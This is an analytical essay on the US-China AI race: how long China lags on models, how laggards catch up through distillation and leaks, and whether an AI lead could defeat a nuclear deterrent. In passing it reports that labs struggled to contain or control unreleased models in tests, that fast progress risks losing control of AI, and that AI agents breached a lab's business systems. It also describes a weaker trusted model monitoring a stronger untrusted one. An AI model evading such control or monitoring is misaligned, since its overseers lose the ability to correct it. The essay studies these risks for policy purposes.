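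Splitting the contest lowers L, the amount a state would lose by coming second, because each side keeps something the other needs. If the United States cut off China's access to AI services, China could respond by withholding robots or industrial equipment, so neither could coerce the other without significant harm to itself. This does little for a middle power, which may be behind both superpowers in every contest Kahl describes. The exceptions are countries that supply a hard-to-replace input, such as the Netherlands, where ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips.

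Of the three arguments, Kahl's is probably the most vulnerable to self-improving AI. He says that an edge does not carry over automatically, but an AI able to do most scientific and engineering work could help carry it over. The country with the best models could use them to design better chips and robots, and then sell those around the world. China's strength in manufacturing would protect it only while factories remained slow to build. That could still be many years, since the physical contest Kahl describes depends on machinery and suppliers that a software breakthrough does not quickly create.

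The June 2025 article in Foreign Affairs is about what the United States should do if it loses the contest over models as well. Its premise was that Chinese companies had nearly caught up and might soon overtake American ones. They have not overtaken them, but the article is still useful because it describes second place in practical detail.

Much of the advice is about avoiding dependence on one supplier. American companies would put a layer of software between their applications and the AI model, so that they could replace the model without rebuilding everything. Standard interfaces would make it easier for customers abroad to switch between Chinese and American models, and to return to American models if the United States regained the lead. The government would also promote ways of judging models on transparency, running costs and how easily users can modify them, as well as raw ability.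 American firms could then compete on those qualities even with weaker models.

Some American companies would end up using Chinese models, which might leak their data or give them harmful answers. The article suggests that these companies send each question to both a powerful model they don't trust and a weaker one they do. A third system would compare the answers, warn the user of risks and block bad answers. Because this is slower and more expensive than using one model, the article proposes starting with medical diagnosis, fraud detection and traffic control, where errors do the most damage. It also argues that American hospitals should use a Chinese diagnostic tool if it is far more accurate than the American ones, after removing or disguising patients' details.

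These measures suit a state that is only slightly behind. A weaker model can often check a stronger one's answer, just as checking a completed crossword is easier than solving one. But if the stronger model recommends a treatment for reasons the weaker one cannot follow, a hospital has to choose between rejecting good advice and trusting the foreign model. Being able to switch models does not help either if the leader stops selling and every alternative is far worse. The article itself warns that disruptions to service could paralyse entire sectors of the economy. A rapid intelligence explosion would make these difficulties normal, rather than occasional, for the state in second place.

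### How large a lead would have to be

In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum question whether a small lead in AI would give a decisive strategic advantage. They number AI systems by capability level and observe that people who favour racing tend to imagine a level at which the leader can dominate everyone below it, including a rival one level down. They think domination might instead require a wide gap, such as level 30 against level 15. Very advanced AI might be able to defeat a country using today's systems but not one whose AI was almost as good.

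They give several reasons to doubt that a leader could open such a gap. If each advance takes more computing power and data than the one before, pushing the frontier is harder than catching up, especially when the follower can learn from the leader's models. A desperate rival might also steal the leader's models or sabotage its data centres. They also cite work by Ding and Allan Dafoe, who infer from earlier general-purpose technologies that AI is unlikely to bring military dominance quickly. On that view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of the most important weapons, and slow progress in robotics would limit how fast the leader could make them.

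The writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, expects Chinese laboratories to follow American ones closely, as other countries followed the United States in building the atomic bomb. Gwern, in *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, asks people who want to race what they would do after reaching AGI a year or two before China. If the winner did nothing, its rival would catch up.

An intelligence explosion could still open such a gap, because the same lag in months amounts to more levels as progress speeds up. A state six months behind is six levels behind when progress runs at one level a month, but 18 levels behind at three levels a month.

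Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that very fast progress would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, and a state that does not control its AI has no decisive advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that the leader would get what it wanted, but it should not reassure the laggard, because an AI outside the leader's control could be at least as dangerous to the laggard as the leader would have been.

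They use a simple game to show how their doubts affect the decision to race. In it, two states each choose whether to make speed their main aim in AI. The numbers in the game represent how well each state does, and only their order is meant to matter.

| | If the rival does not race | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The state does not race | 3 | 0 |
| The state races, as advocates of racing see it | 4 | 2 |
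| The state races, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it | 3 | 1 |

Advocates of racing think a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. This view can be represented by payoffs of 4 if the state races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if only the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain a decisive advantage, and the payoff when both race to 1, because a race makes catastrophe more likely. Racing then brings no benefit if the rival holds back, but it is still better than holding back if the rival races, by 1 to 0. A state unsure of its rival would therefore have reason to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, but they stress that it can influence the rival's choice through agreements and possibly threats.

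They leave the 0 unchanged, although their own doubts are a reason to raise it. Elsewhere they note that losing would be much less frightening if the winner had no decisive advantage, since it could not dominate all the other nations together, and those nations might eventually catch up. Suppose a state that held back while its rival raced could expect 2. It would then do better by holding back than by racing too, which would give it 1. If the rival also held back, the state would lose nothing by having done so. Whether racing makes sense in this game therefore depends on how badly off the loser would be.

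## How long a lead in AI models lasts

People who think second place would be ruinous expect the leader to stay ahead long enough to use its advantage, while those who think it survivable expect the laggard to catch up before then. Outsiders can test the models that American and Chinese companies release, so there is more evidence on how long a lead lasts than on most other disputed questions about the race.

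*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), distinguishes two ways to measure a lag. The backward lag is how long ago the leader first had a model as good as the laggard's current best. The forward lag is how long the laggard will take to match the leader's current best. The two are equal as long as both sides improve steadily, but if the leader has just made an unusually big jump, the forward lag grows while the backward lag stays short. Nearly all published figures are backward lags, because estimating the forward lag requires a forecast.

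### The lag before July 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many benchmarks (standard tests for AI) into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that every model to top the index since 2023 was American, and that the best Chinese model trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

Epoch also compared open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, with closed ones. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no model had been clearly better. On average, that date was four months earlier. This rule favours open models, because Epoch counted one as level if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the resampled versions of the data. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher actual score, the lag grew to six months. The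 average gap in scores was 8 points. The best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch, and at that rate a gain of 8 points takes almost seven months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models, and keeps some of its tests private so that developers cannot train their models to pass them. CAISI (2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the leading models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as an OpenAI model from the previous December. At finding and exploiting software flaws, it matched an Anthropic model four months older.

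Britain's AI Security Institute estimates that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 465*).

Other reports give the gap as a percentage. Caixin Global (2026) cites Stanford University's AI Index, which put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent. In October the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 per cent and called that the lowest on record. A gap that looks tiny as a percentage could still be long in time, just as two students may score 97 and 99 on an easy exam even if one is a year ahead of the other.

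### Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights within two weeks. American officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6–12 months behind, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Analysts had not expected a Chinese model this powerful until early 2027, according to Fortune (2026), and some thought it could cut the gap to weeks, Shen reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes in Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, estimated there that the gap had fallen from 6–9 months to 3–5 months. In February, he had observed in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026) that a new open model sets off talk of this kind every four to six months.

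The excitement had some basis. Counterpoint Research (2026) reports that K3 scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that rates AI models, behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 beat both at building web pages, in a ranking based on people's votes for the result they prefer. Moonshot also published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12. However, the benchmarks included no cyber tests and little serious mathematics.

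K3 did much worse on the tests Moonshot had left out. The Decoder reports that K3 got about 39 per cent right on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models got close to 90. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after K3's release, describes a test in which models tried to break into a simulated company network. K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, though it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. When asked to turn 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's code into working attacks, the best American models gained full control of the target in about 20 cases and K3 in none. These were early results from a few tests.

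Using the first independent scores, scaling01 calculated that K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the Epoch index and only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' index. However, more than half of Artificial Analysis' index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese laboratories' models do well on.

| Who measured | What they compared | Backward lag in months |
|---|---|---|
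| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models since 2023 | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open and best closed models, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | About 6 |
| UK AI Security Institute, quoted by Clark | Open models on cyber tasks, 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Epoch index, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
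| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

Without the last row, the estimates suggest that China was four to eight months behind in the middle of 2026. Later estimates disagree about whether the gap is shrinking or growing. In September, Tom's Hardware reported in *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* that a study by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, put the lag at four months. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that it could reach nine months because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation.

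Forecasts of when Chinese models will match Anthropic's suggest a longer lag. scaling01 estimates that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic's partners received in April 2026, would score 161 on the Epoch index. By extending the trend for Chinese models, scaling01 expects one of them to reach that score in March 2027, 11 months later. Extending the trends of the two fastest Chinese laboratories separately gives a lag of a little under nine months. The forecasting group Sentinel gives a 73 per cent chance that a Chinese model will reach 160, the level of Fable 5, by March 2027, nine months after Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026.

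### How a laggard catches up

The cheapest way to catch up is to use ideas that others have published or demonstrated. A rival can learn a training method from a paper, and can see from a product that a goal is reachable, which saves it from spending money on dead ends. OpenAI did not publish the method behind o1, for example, but DeepSeek still had a similar model four months later. Laboratories can publish less, but they can't hide what a product does while selling it. The leader can learn from its rivals in the same way. TechInformed reports that Moonshot released a technical report along with K3's weights, so any American engineer can read the report.

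People who change employers bring knowledge that is missing from published papers, such as which experiments failed and how to rescue a training run that is going wrong. One person can matter a great deal. The United States held the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen under suspicion for five years, then let him go to China in 1955, where he led the missile programme. Visa rules, contracts and company secrecy all slow this transfer of knowledge. It is hard to say how much it contributed to Chinese progress in 2026, because nobody can measure the knowledge that new employees bring.

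Distillation transfers skills through examples of good answers, without revealing how the stronger model works. The laggard can train its model on the stronger model's replies and also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's answers, which saves a great deal of experimentation. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). In talks that July, Chinese officials had reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026).

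The Chinese defence is partly right. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Sources disagree about how much it helps. One American official told Reuters that the American government considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Since about the autumn of 2025, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis' index, despite having fewer chips. scaling01 thinks distillation may be part of the reason, but so may luck, training aimed at well-known tests, and the fact that following is easier than leading.

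The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 is weaker in cyber tasks than in others. That would make sense, because American companies block many requests for working attacks, and a model can't learn from answers it never receives. A leader can protect a skill by refusing to sell it. It can also close suspicious accounts, although a determined customer can open new ones.

Open weights give others the finished model. They do little for China at the frontier, because the leading American laboratories keep their best weights secret, but they help everyone else much more. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* points out that Moonshot could spread K3 far beyond its own data centres by publishing the model's weights. A middle power that never trained a large model can therefore be less than a year behind the United States, provided that Chinese companies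 keep publishing theirs. Moonshot requires large businesses that sell access to K3 to sign a separate agreement, but it places no such condition on internal use.

Thieves who took a closed model's weights would get everything the model can do, including skills the company has never sold, and the lag would disappear at once. But they would still need chips, and a single theft would not give them the next model. Two incidents in October 2026 show how hard the laboratories are to defend. Police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). The engineer later pleaded not guilty. A security start-up also sent AI agents into Anthropic's business systems and reached salary records in under 12 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (2026).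 In both cases the company found no sign that anyone had reached its weights, which is mildly reassuring, although a competent spy agency would try not to leave one.

The laggard's own research is the only one of these channels that the leader cannot close by keeping secrets, and China does plenty of it. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts America's three leading laboratories with a changing group of dozens in China, any of which might produce the next surprise. Sanctions on one company would therefore not stop the rest. But these companies share a small supply of chips, which makes it harder for any of them to attempt the largest training runs. gleech, in *The best Chinese LLMs offer*, describes them as severely short of compute. One sign of how they cope is that K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make the fullest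 use of a chip, which let researchers run more experiments on the same hardware.

### What public tests miss

The public lag covers only models that outsiders can test, and American companies hold back some of their strongest. Anthropic's employees had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the first partners got it and more than three months before the public got Fable 5. If a Chinese model matches Mythos Preview in March 2027, as scaling01 projects, that will be 11 months after the partners got access but more than a year after the employees did. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had struggled to contain or control them in tests.

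A hidden lead is valuable mainly if the company can use it. A company can use an unreleased model for AI research, or let its government use it, without customers noticing. A model that its makers don't trust to follow instructions is much less useful. Chinese companies may also be withholding models, but scaling01 thinks they spend less time on safety tests before release, so their public models are probably closer to their best. Holding a model back also stops rivals from distilling it, because they cannot query it. So when American companies delay a release, the gap between public models narrows even though the real gap may be growing.

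Benchmarks can also hide differences that matter in real work, because developers know what the public tests contain and can train for them. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how much the choice of test matters.

| Share of the test passed, in per cent | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91 | 91 | 96 |
| Public software repairs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75 | 87 | 81 |
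| Private test of rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 42 | 61 | 78 |

GLM-5.2 scored 6 points below GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points below it on the private one. Some of that difference may arise because the private test is harder, rather than because it is secret, since models get similar scores on easy tests. Either way, a government that judged the gap by the public test would underestimate it.

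For many buyers, though, the Chinese models are already good enough. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., 2026) argues that almost nobody used DeepSeek's famous 2025 model for valuable work, whereas GLM 5.3 and K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic earns its money from. A customer who needs a competent program gains little from a model that can also solve research mathematics. So the gap is probably smaller than the benchmarks suggest for ordinary business, and larger for the hardest problems, including cyberattacks and AI research.

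Running a copied model also takes chips. If each of K3's parameters takes up one byte, a single copy fills the memory of about twenty Nvidia H200 chips. A ministry can afford that many, but running millions of copies for a whole economy would take far more. Kahl's figures from January 2026 imply that American firms have about seven times as much AI compute as Chinese firms, and Parrack estimates nine times as much.

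Even that may understate the difference in useful work. K3 generally needs more computation than the best American models to reach an answer, according to scaling01. If a Chinese model used twice as much for each task, a country with a ninth of the chips could do only an eighteenth of the work. So a state can catch up in capability and still get much less work done with its AI.

### Whether AI research is speeding up

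All this evidence of catch-up comes from a period when people still did much of the AI research. If AI takes over that work, the leader could start to advance faster than others can copy it. But Chinese laboratories also use AI for research, so this would happen only if AI sped up the leader's research more than theirs.

Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, looked for this effect in its own work and in October 2026 reported no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

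Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements may be compatible. If each advance is harder to find than the last, a laboratory might need a great deal of AI help just to keep its old pace, so AI could be a major factor in its gains without speeding them up. The situation may also have changed in the autumn. The October finding deserves more weight for now because the company based it on measurements.

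The AI Futures Project thinks the acceleration has begun. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. All its authors now hold this view, though even the one who had expected such AI soonest previously gave only even odds of it arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. If the estimate is right, that laboratory could pull away from American rivals as well as Chinese ones. But an estimate for one company is a narrow basis for such a large change in forecast, especially since DeepMind measured its own progress and found no such effect.

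Epoch's index also jumped in the autumn. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November gives Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174 points. Fable 5 had about 160 in June, so Anthropic gained in five months what the leading models used to gain in a year. This could be the start of an acceleration, but the index is noisy, and one jump does not establish a new trend. A larger model can also produce such a jump without AI doing any of the research, and in July scaling01 expected American laboratories to release much larger models soon.

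### From a six-month lag to a year of catching up

A laggard six months behind might take much longer than six months to catch up, even if the leader stopped completely. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) explains why with a simple model. The laggard advances through its own research and through diffusion, meaning whatever it learns from the leader by any channel. Diffusion is fast when the laggard has a lot to learn, but it slows as the gap closes, and near the end the laggard has to rely on its own slower research.

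In symbols, the follower's own research adds *a* units of capability a month, and diffusion closes a fraction *δ* of the gap each month. If the gap is *G* when the leader stops, the follower moves at a speed of *a* + *δG* at first and slows as *G* shrinks. It catches up after

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ* months, where *u* = *δG* / *a*.

The variable *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops. If *u* is close to zero, catching up takes about as long as the lag. The larger *u* is, the longer the follower takes to close the last part of the gap.

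Gan uses a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months. Both are judgements by the AI Futures Project, so the model shows only what would have to be true if catching up took a year. In the simple version, *u* would be about 3.9, so about 80 per cent of the follower's progress would come from the leader. A gap that starts at six months of the leader's progress would shrink to about three and a half months' worth after three months, a little under two after six, and less than one after nine, and would close after 12.

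In Gan's fuller version, where research speeds up as AI improves, the share from diffusion is 81 per cent. The follower's own research would then run at about 13 per cent of the leader's pace at the same level of capability. With as much compute as the leader, the follower would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. These results depend heavily on the inputs. If the lag were eight months and catching up still took 12, the share from diffusion would be only 58 per cent.

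The same equations show what would change the lag while both sides keep developing AI. If the leader doubled its speed while the follower's own research and the rate of leakage stayed the same, the gap in capability would settle at a little over twice its old size. The lag would grow only from six months to just under seven, because the leader would gain more capability each month. If instead the leader kept its old speed and halved the rate of leakage, the lag would double to 12 months. So an intelligence explosion could be under way with little change in the lag, whereas better secrecy would lengthen it noticeably.

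### Patterns that would favour each side

A constant lag in months can mean a growing gap in capability if the leader speeds up, so measuring the gap also requires knowing how fast the leader is improving. Until the summer of 2026, the leading models improved steadily and China stayed four to eight months behind, roughly as people who think second place is survivable would expect. Their case would be stronger still if the lag stayed that short on private tests and in the hardest kinds of work, and if Chinese models kept improving after American companies had made distillation difficult.

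People who expect losing the race to be ruinous would look for a forward lag that grows with each generation of models, and for skills that rivals still can't reproduce after the leader has used them for a year. They would also expect Chinese progress to slow once the leaders withheld their best systems, because a follower that depends on diffusion for most of its progress has few other ways to advance.

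The next test is how soon a Chinese model reaches the 174 points that Fable 5.2 scored in November 2026. If one does so by about May 2027, China will have kept its lag near six months despite an unusually large American jump, and the survivable view will look much stronger. If Moonshot improves at the 13.8 points a year that scaling01 calculates for it, K3's successors would not reach that score until about November 2027. By then, American laboratories would be near 208 if they kept up their pace of the second half of 2026. The gap would be slightly larger than the one between the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and GPT-5.5 of April 2026.

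## Whether an AI lead could defeat a nuclear-armed rival

A lead of several months, or even a year, would threaten a nuclear-armed rival's independence only if the leader could use it to remove the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. That ability can protect even a weak state such as North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's and 7 per cent of America's, and whose economy is tiny compared with either country's. Before 1945, a state that weak would have needed a powerful ally to survive a determined enemy. North Korea can deter an invasion on its own because it could destroy cities without first defeating the armies that defend them.

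In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, the political scientist James Fearon compares war between major powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He likens a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can win if it cares more about the outcome, as a government fighting for its survival usually does.

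Second-strike capability therefore limits how much a laggard can lose, because the leader cannot invade it or overthrow its government without risking its own cities. The laggard could still end up much worse off than it is today, since the leader could take its export markets, break into its networks and win disputes over issues that matter less to the laggard. Fearon thinks a state with much better AI might even seize marginal territory from a nuclear power.

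### What the leader would have to do

In "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?", a 2025 Foreign Affairs article, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy asked whether AI would end the situation in which two nuclear powers can each destroy the other even after being hit first. They revisited the argument in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. A state leading in AI could destroy its rival's weapons before launch (strategists call this a splendid first strike), disable the systems that carry the order to fire, or intercept the missiles in flight. It would probably try all three at once, since each could make up for failures in the others.

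Submarines are the hardest targets to find. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, radar barely penetrates seawater, and the sea distorts sound. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with one another.

Russia and China also carry missiles on trucks, which hide in tunnels and under bridges or netting. Finding a truck once is not enough, because it can move before a warhead arrives. A truck that can drive in any direction at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 700 square kilometres 15 minutes after it was last seen. If the leader could keep watching the truck and correct the warhead's aim until 90 seconds before impact, the area would shrink to about 7 square kilometres.

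Missile silos are fixed targets, but destroying one takes almost a direct hit, and the defender may launch its missile before the attack arrives. The Pentagon believes China is preparing to launch on warning, which means firing as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles.

Disabling command systems might not prevent retaliation either. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct nuclear hit. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically if an attack killed the leadership.

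Missile defences would then have to stop whatever survived. They would have less than 30 minutes to track warheads moving at 20 times the speed of sound, tell them apart from decoys and hit them.

### How many warheads would get through

Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* that China has about 620 warheads and keeps most of them in storage. Their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, suggests that only about 34 were on missiles in January, though they consider that number very uncertain. The calculation below covers an attack on the whole arsenal and a surprise attack in which only those 34 could be fired. It assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others'.

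| Share destroyed or intercepted | Average getting through, of 620 | Chance that at least one does | Average getting through, of 34 | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 62 | Almost 100 per cent | 3.4 | 97 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 6.2 | 99.8 per cent | 0.34 | 29 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 0.62 | 46 per cent | 0.034 | 3 per cent |

A leader that destroyed 97 per cent of the warheads before launch and intercepted 97 per cent of the rest would stop 99.9 per cent of them. Against the full arsenal, it would still face nearly even odds of at least one nuclear explosion on its territory. To cut that chance to 1 per cent, it would have to stop about 99.998 per cent. Most of China's long-range warheads have an estimated yield of 425 kilotons, roughly 28 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

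Not all 620 warheads could reach the continental United States. About 480 are for intercontinental or submarine-launched missiles, and most of the others are for regional targets. If each warhead has a 99.9 per cent chance of being stopped, counting only those 480 lowers the chance of at least one getting through from 46 to 38 per cent.

In reality, failures would probably come in clusters. Each of China's six missile submarines carries 12 missiles, so if the leader lost track of one submarine it could face 12 warheads at once. A 5 per cent chance of that gives the same average as the bottom row, about 0.6 warheads, but a failure would be much worse.

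Strategists disagree about how useful it is to stop most, but not all, of a rival's nuclear warheads. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think that destroying 90 per cent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remainder would be devastating. American policy has long aimed at "damage limitation", on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. That makes sense for a government that expects an attack anyway and would rather face six warheads than 620. But a government that wants to use an AI lead to dominate a rival can choose not to attack and will then probably face no warheads, so it could be deterred even if it expected to stop 99.9 per cent of the rival's arsenal.

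A surprise attack seems to have much better odds, but the leader would also have to destroy the stored warheads before China could mount them, and the central storage site is a hardened facility in the Qinling mountains. Kristensen and colleagues expect any attack to follow a period of rising tension, during which China could mount its warheads and move its launchers into tunnels. A leader that used its advantage to make threats would give China time to do this, so only a leader willing to start a nuclear war without warning would get the better odds.

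If the United States were behind, disarming it would be harder still. It has more than twice as many warheads as the highest projection for China in 2035 (1,500), and its submarines have direct access to two oceans.

### The case that AI could do it

Aschenbrenner's comparison with the 1991 Gulf War is about conventional armies, and Iraq had no nuclear weapons. But in *Situational Awareness* he argues that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would overcome a nuclear deterrent too. He imagines sensors and tiny drones finding and sabotaging the weapons, and he expects robot factories to build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. He cites Israel's defence against an Iranian attack with 300 missiles, 99 per cent of which Israel and its allies reportedly intercepted.

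That example also shows how much more a nuclear defence has to achieve. Three of the 300 missiles would have got through, which a country can survive if they carry ordinary explosives. Defending a continent is also harder than defending a small country. Winter-Levy says the United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but could not stop Russia's.

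*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a more detailed case that does not depend on robots. Pimpale thinks disarming a nuclear power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold. The leader could then afford several huge projects at once. Radar satellites would look for trucks and for the faint wakes that submarines leave on the surface, while other satellites would use lasers to search the top 200 metres of the sea. Underwater drones would follow the submarines they found. Tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit.

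Pimpale also expects more accurate missiles to weaken the moral taboo against nuclear attack. A missile that can land within a few metres of a silo can destroy it with a much smaller warhead. He estimates that a strike might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of millions.

Pimpale's argument about missile defence relies on the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of countering it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can bankrupt the defender. Pimpale supposes that AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the lagging state's missile still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, but he forecasts a tenfold one, which would leave the interceptor at $1 million, the same price as the missile. The lagging state could also still add cheap decoys.

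Even a tenfold fall in costs would be difficult. Pimpale gives the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 49 to 69 per cent of their money on research, development and administration. If AI did all of that work for free, their costs would fall by only half to two-thirds. A tenfold fall would also require cutting production and launch costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks much of this remaining cost is hidden intellectual labour too. For example, a star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This may well be true of specialised electronics, but it would be harder for AI to cut the cost of fuel, metal and factory space.

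Faster research could also make hidden submarines practical to find. As an illustration, not a prediction, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, before the last of America's 12 planned Columbia-class missile submarines had first deployed. Even if that doesn't happen, a navy that designs a submarine to stay hidden for decades has to bet on how quickly detection technology will improve.

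The leader might not need to build anything new to find mobile launchers. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. Winter-Levy notes that if better AI found launchers in that material, the rival might not know anything had changed. This seems to be the most dangerous possibility, because the leader could act quickly using sensors and missiles it already had. Better analysis would help less against submarines, since few existing sensors can detect them.

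### Countermeasures, testing and time

The laggard could make the leader's task harder without equally good AI. It could hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers or play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers. If its trucks drove twice as fast, the area the leader had to search or bomb would be four times as large. Russia and China can also keep submarines near home, where it is easier to protect them and to sabotage an enemy's sensors. A colleague of Fearon's suggests putting missile submarines in lakes, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Qinghai Lake in China.

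AI could also help with deception. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes the RAND researcher Edward Geist's view that AI may act as a "fog of war machine". An AI trained to recognise launchers can be good at identifying what would make a fake convincing. Geist also thinks combining data from so many sensors may be too hard for any computer to do in time, though Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far.

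Even a perfect missile shield would not stop every nuclear weapon. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that could cross an ocean underwater. Fearon points out that a state afraid of losing its deterrent could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into the leading state's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. The leading state might catch most of them with AI, but it could never be sure it had caught them all.

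The leader also could not rehearse the attack. It could test one missile, but it could not practise sinking every Chinese submarine and destroying every launcher within a few minutes. If the plan had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, the chance that all of them would succeed is about 37 per cent. The leader could reduce the risk from random failures by sending two warheads to each target, but this would not help if it had overlooked a submarine or mistaken a dummy launcher for a real one. An AI could run millions of simulations of the attack, but they would not reveal a hidden launcher that the programmers had left out.

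The other obstacle is that satellite networks and missile defences take years to build, and China was only roughly four to eight months behind in the middle of 2026. If that lag held, China would match the AI that designed these systems long before the leader finished building them. China could then use its own AI to make missiles and decoys more cheaply, and it could start responding as soon as it saw satellites going into orbit. Pimpale's scenario would work only if the leader's advantage in capability grew so large that China could not respond effectively during those years.

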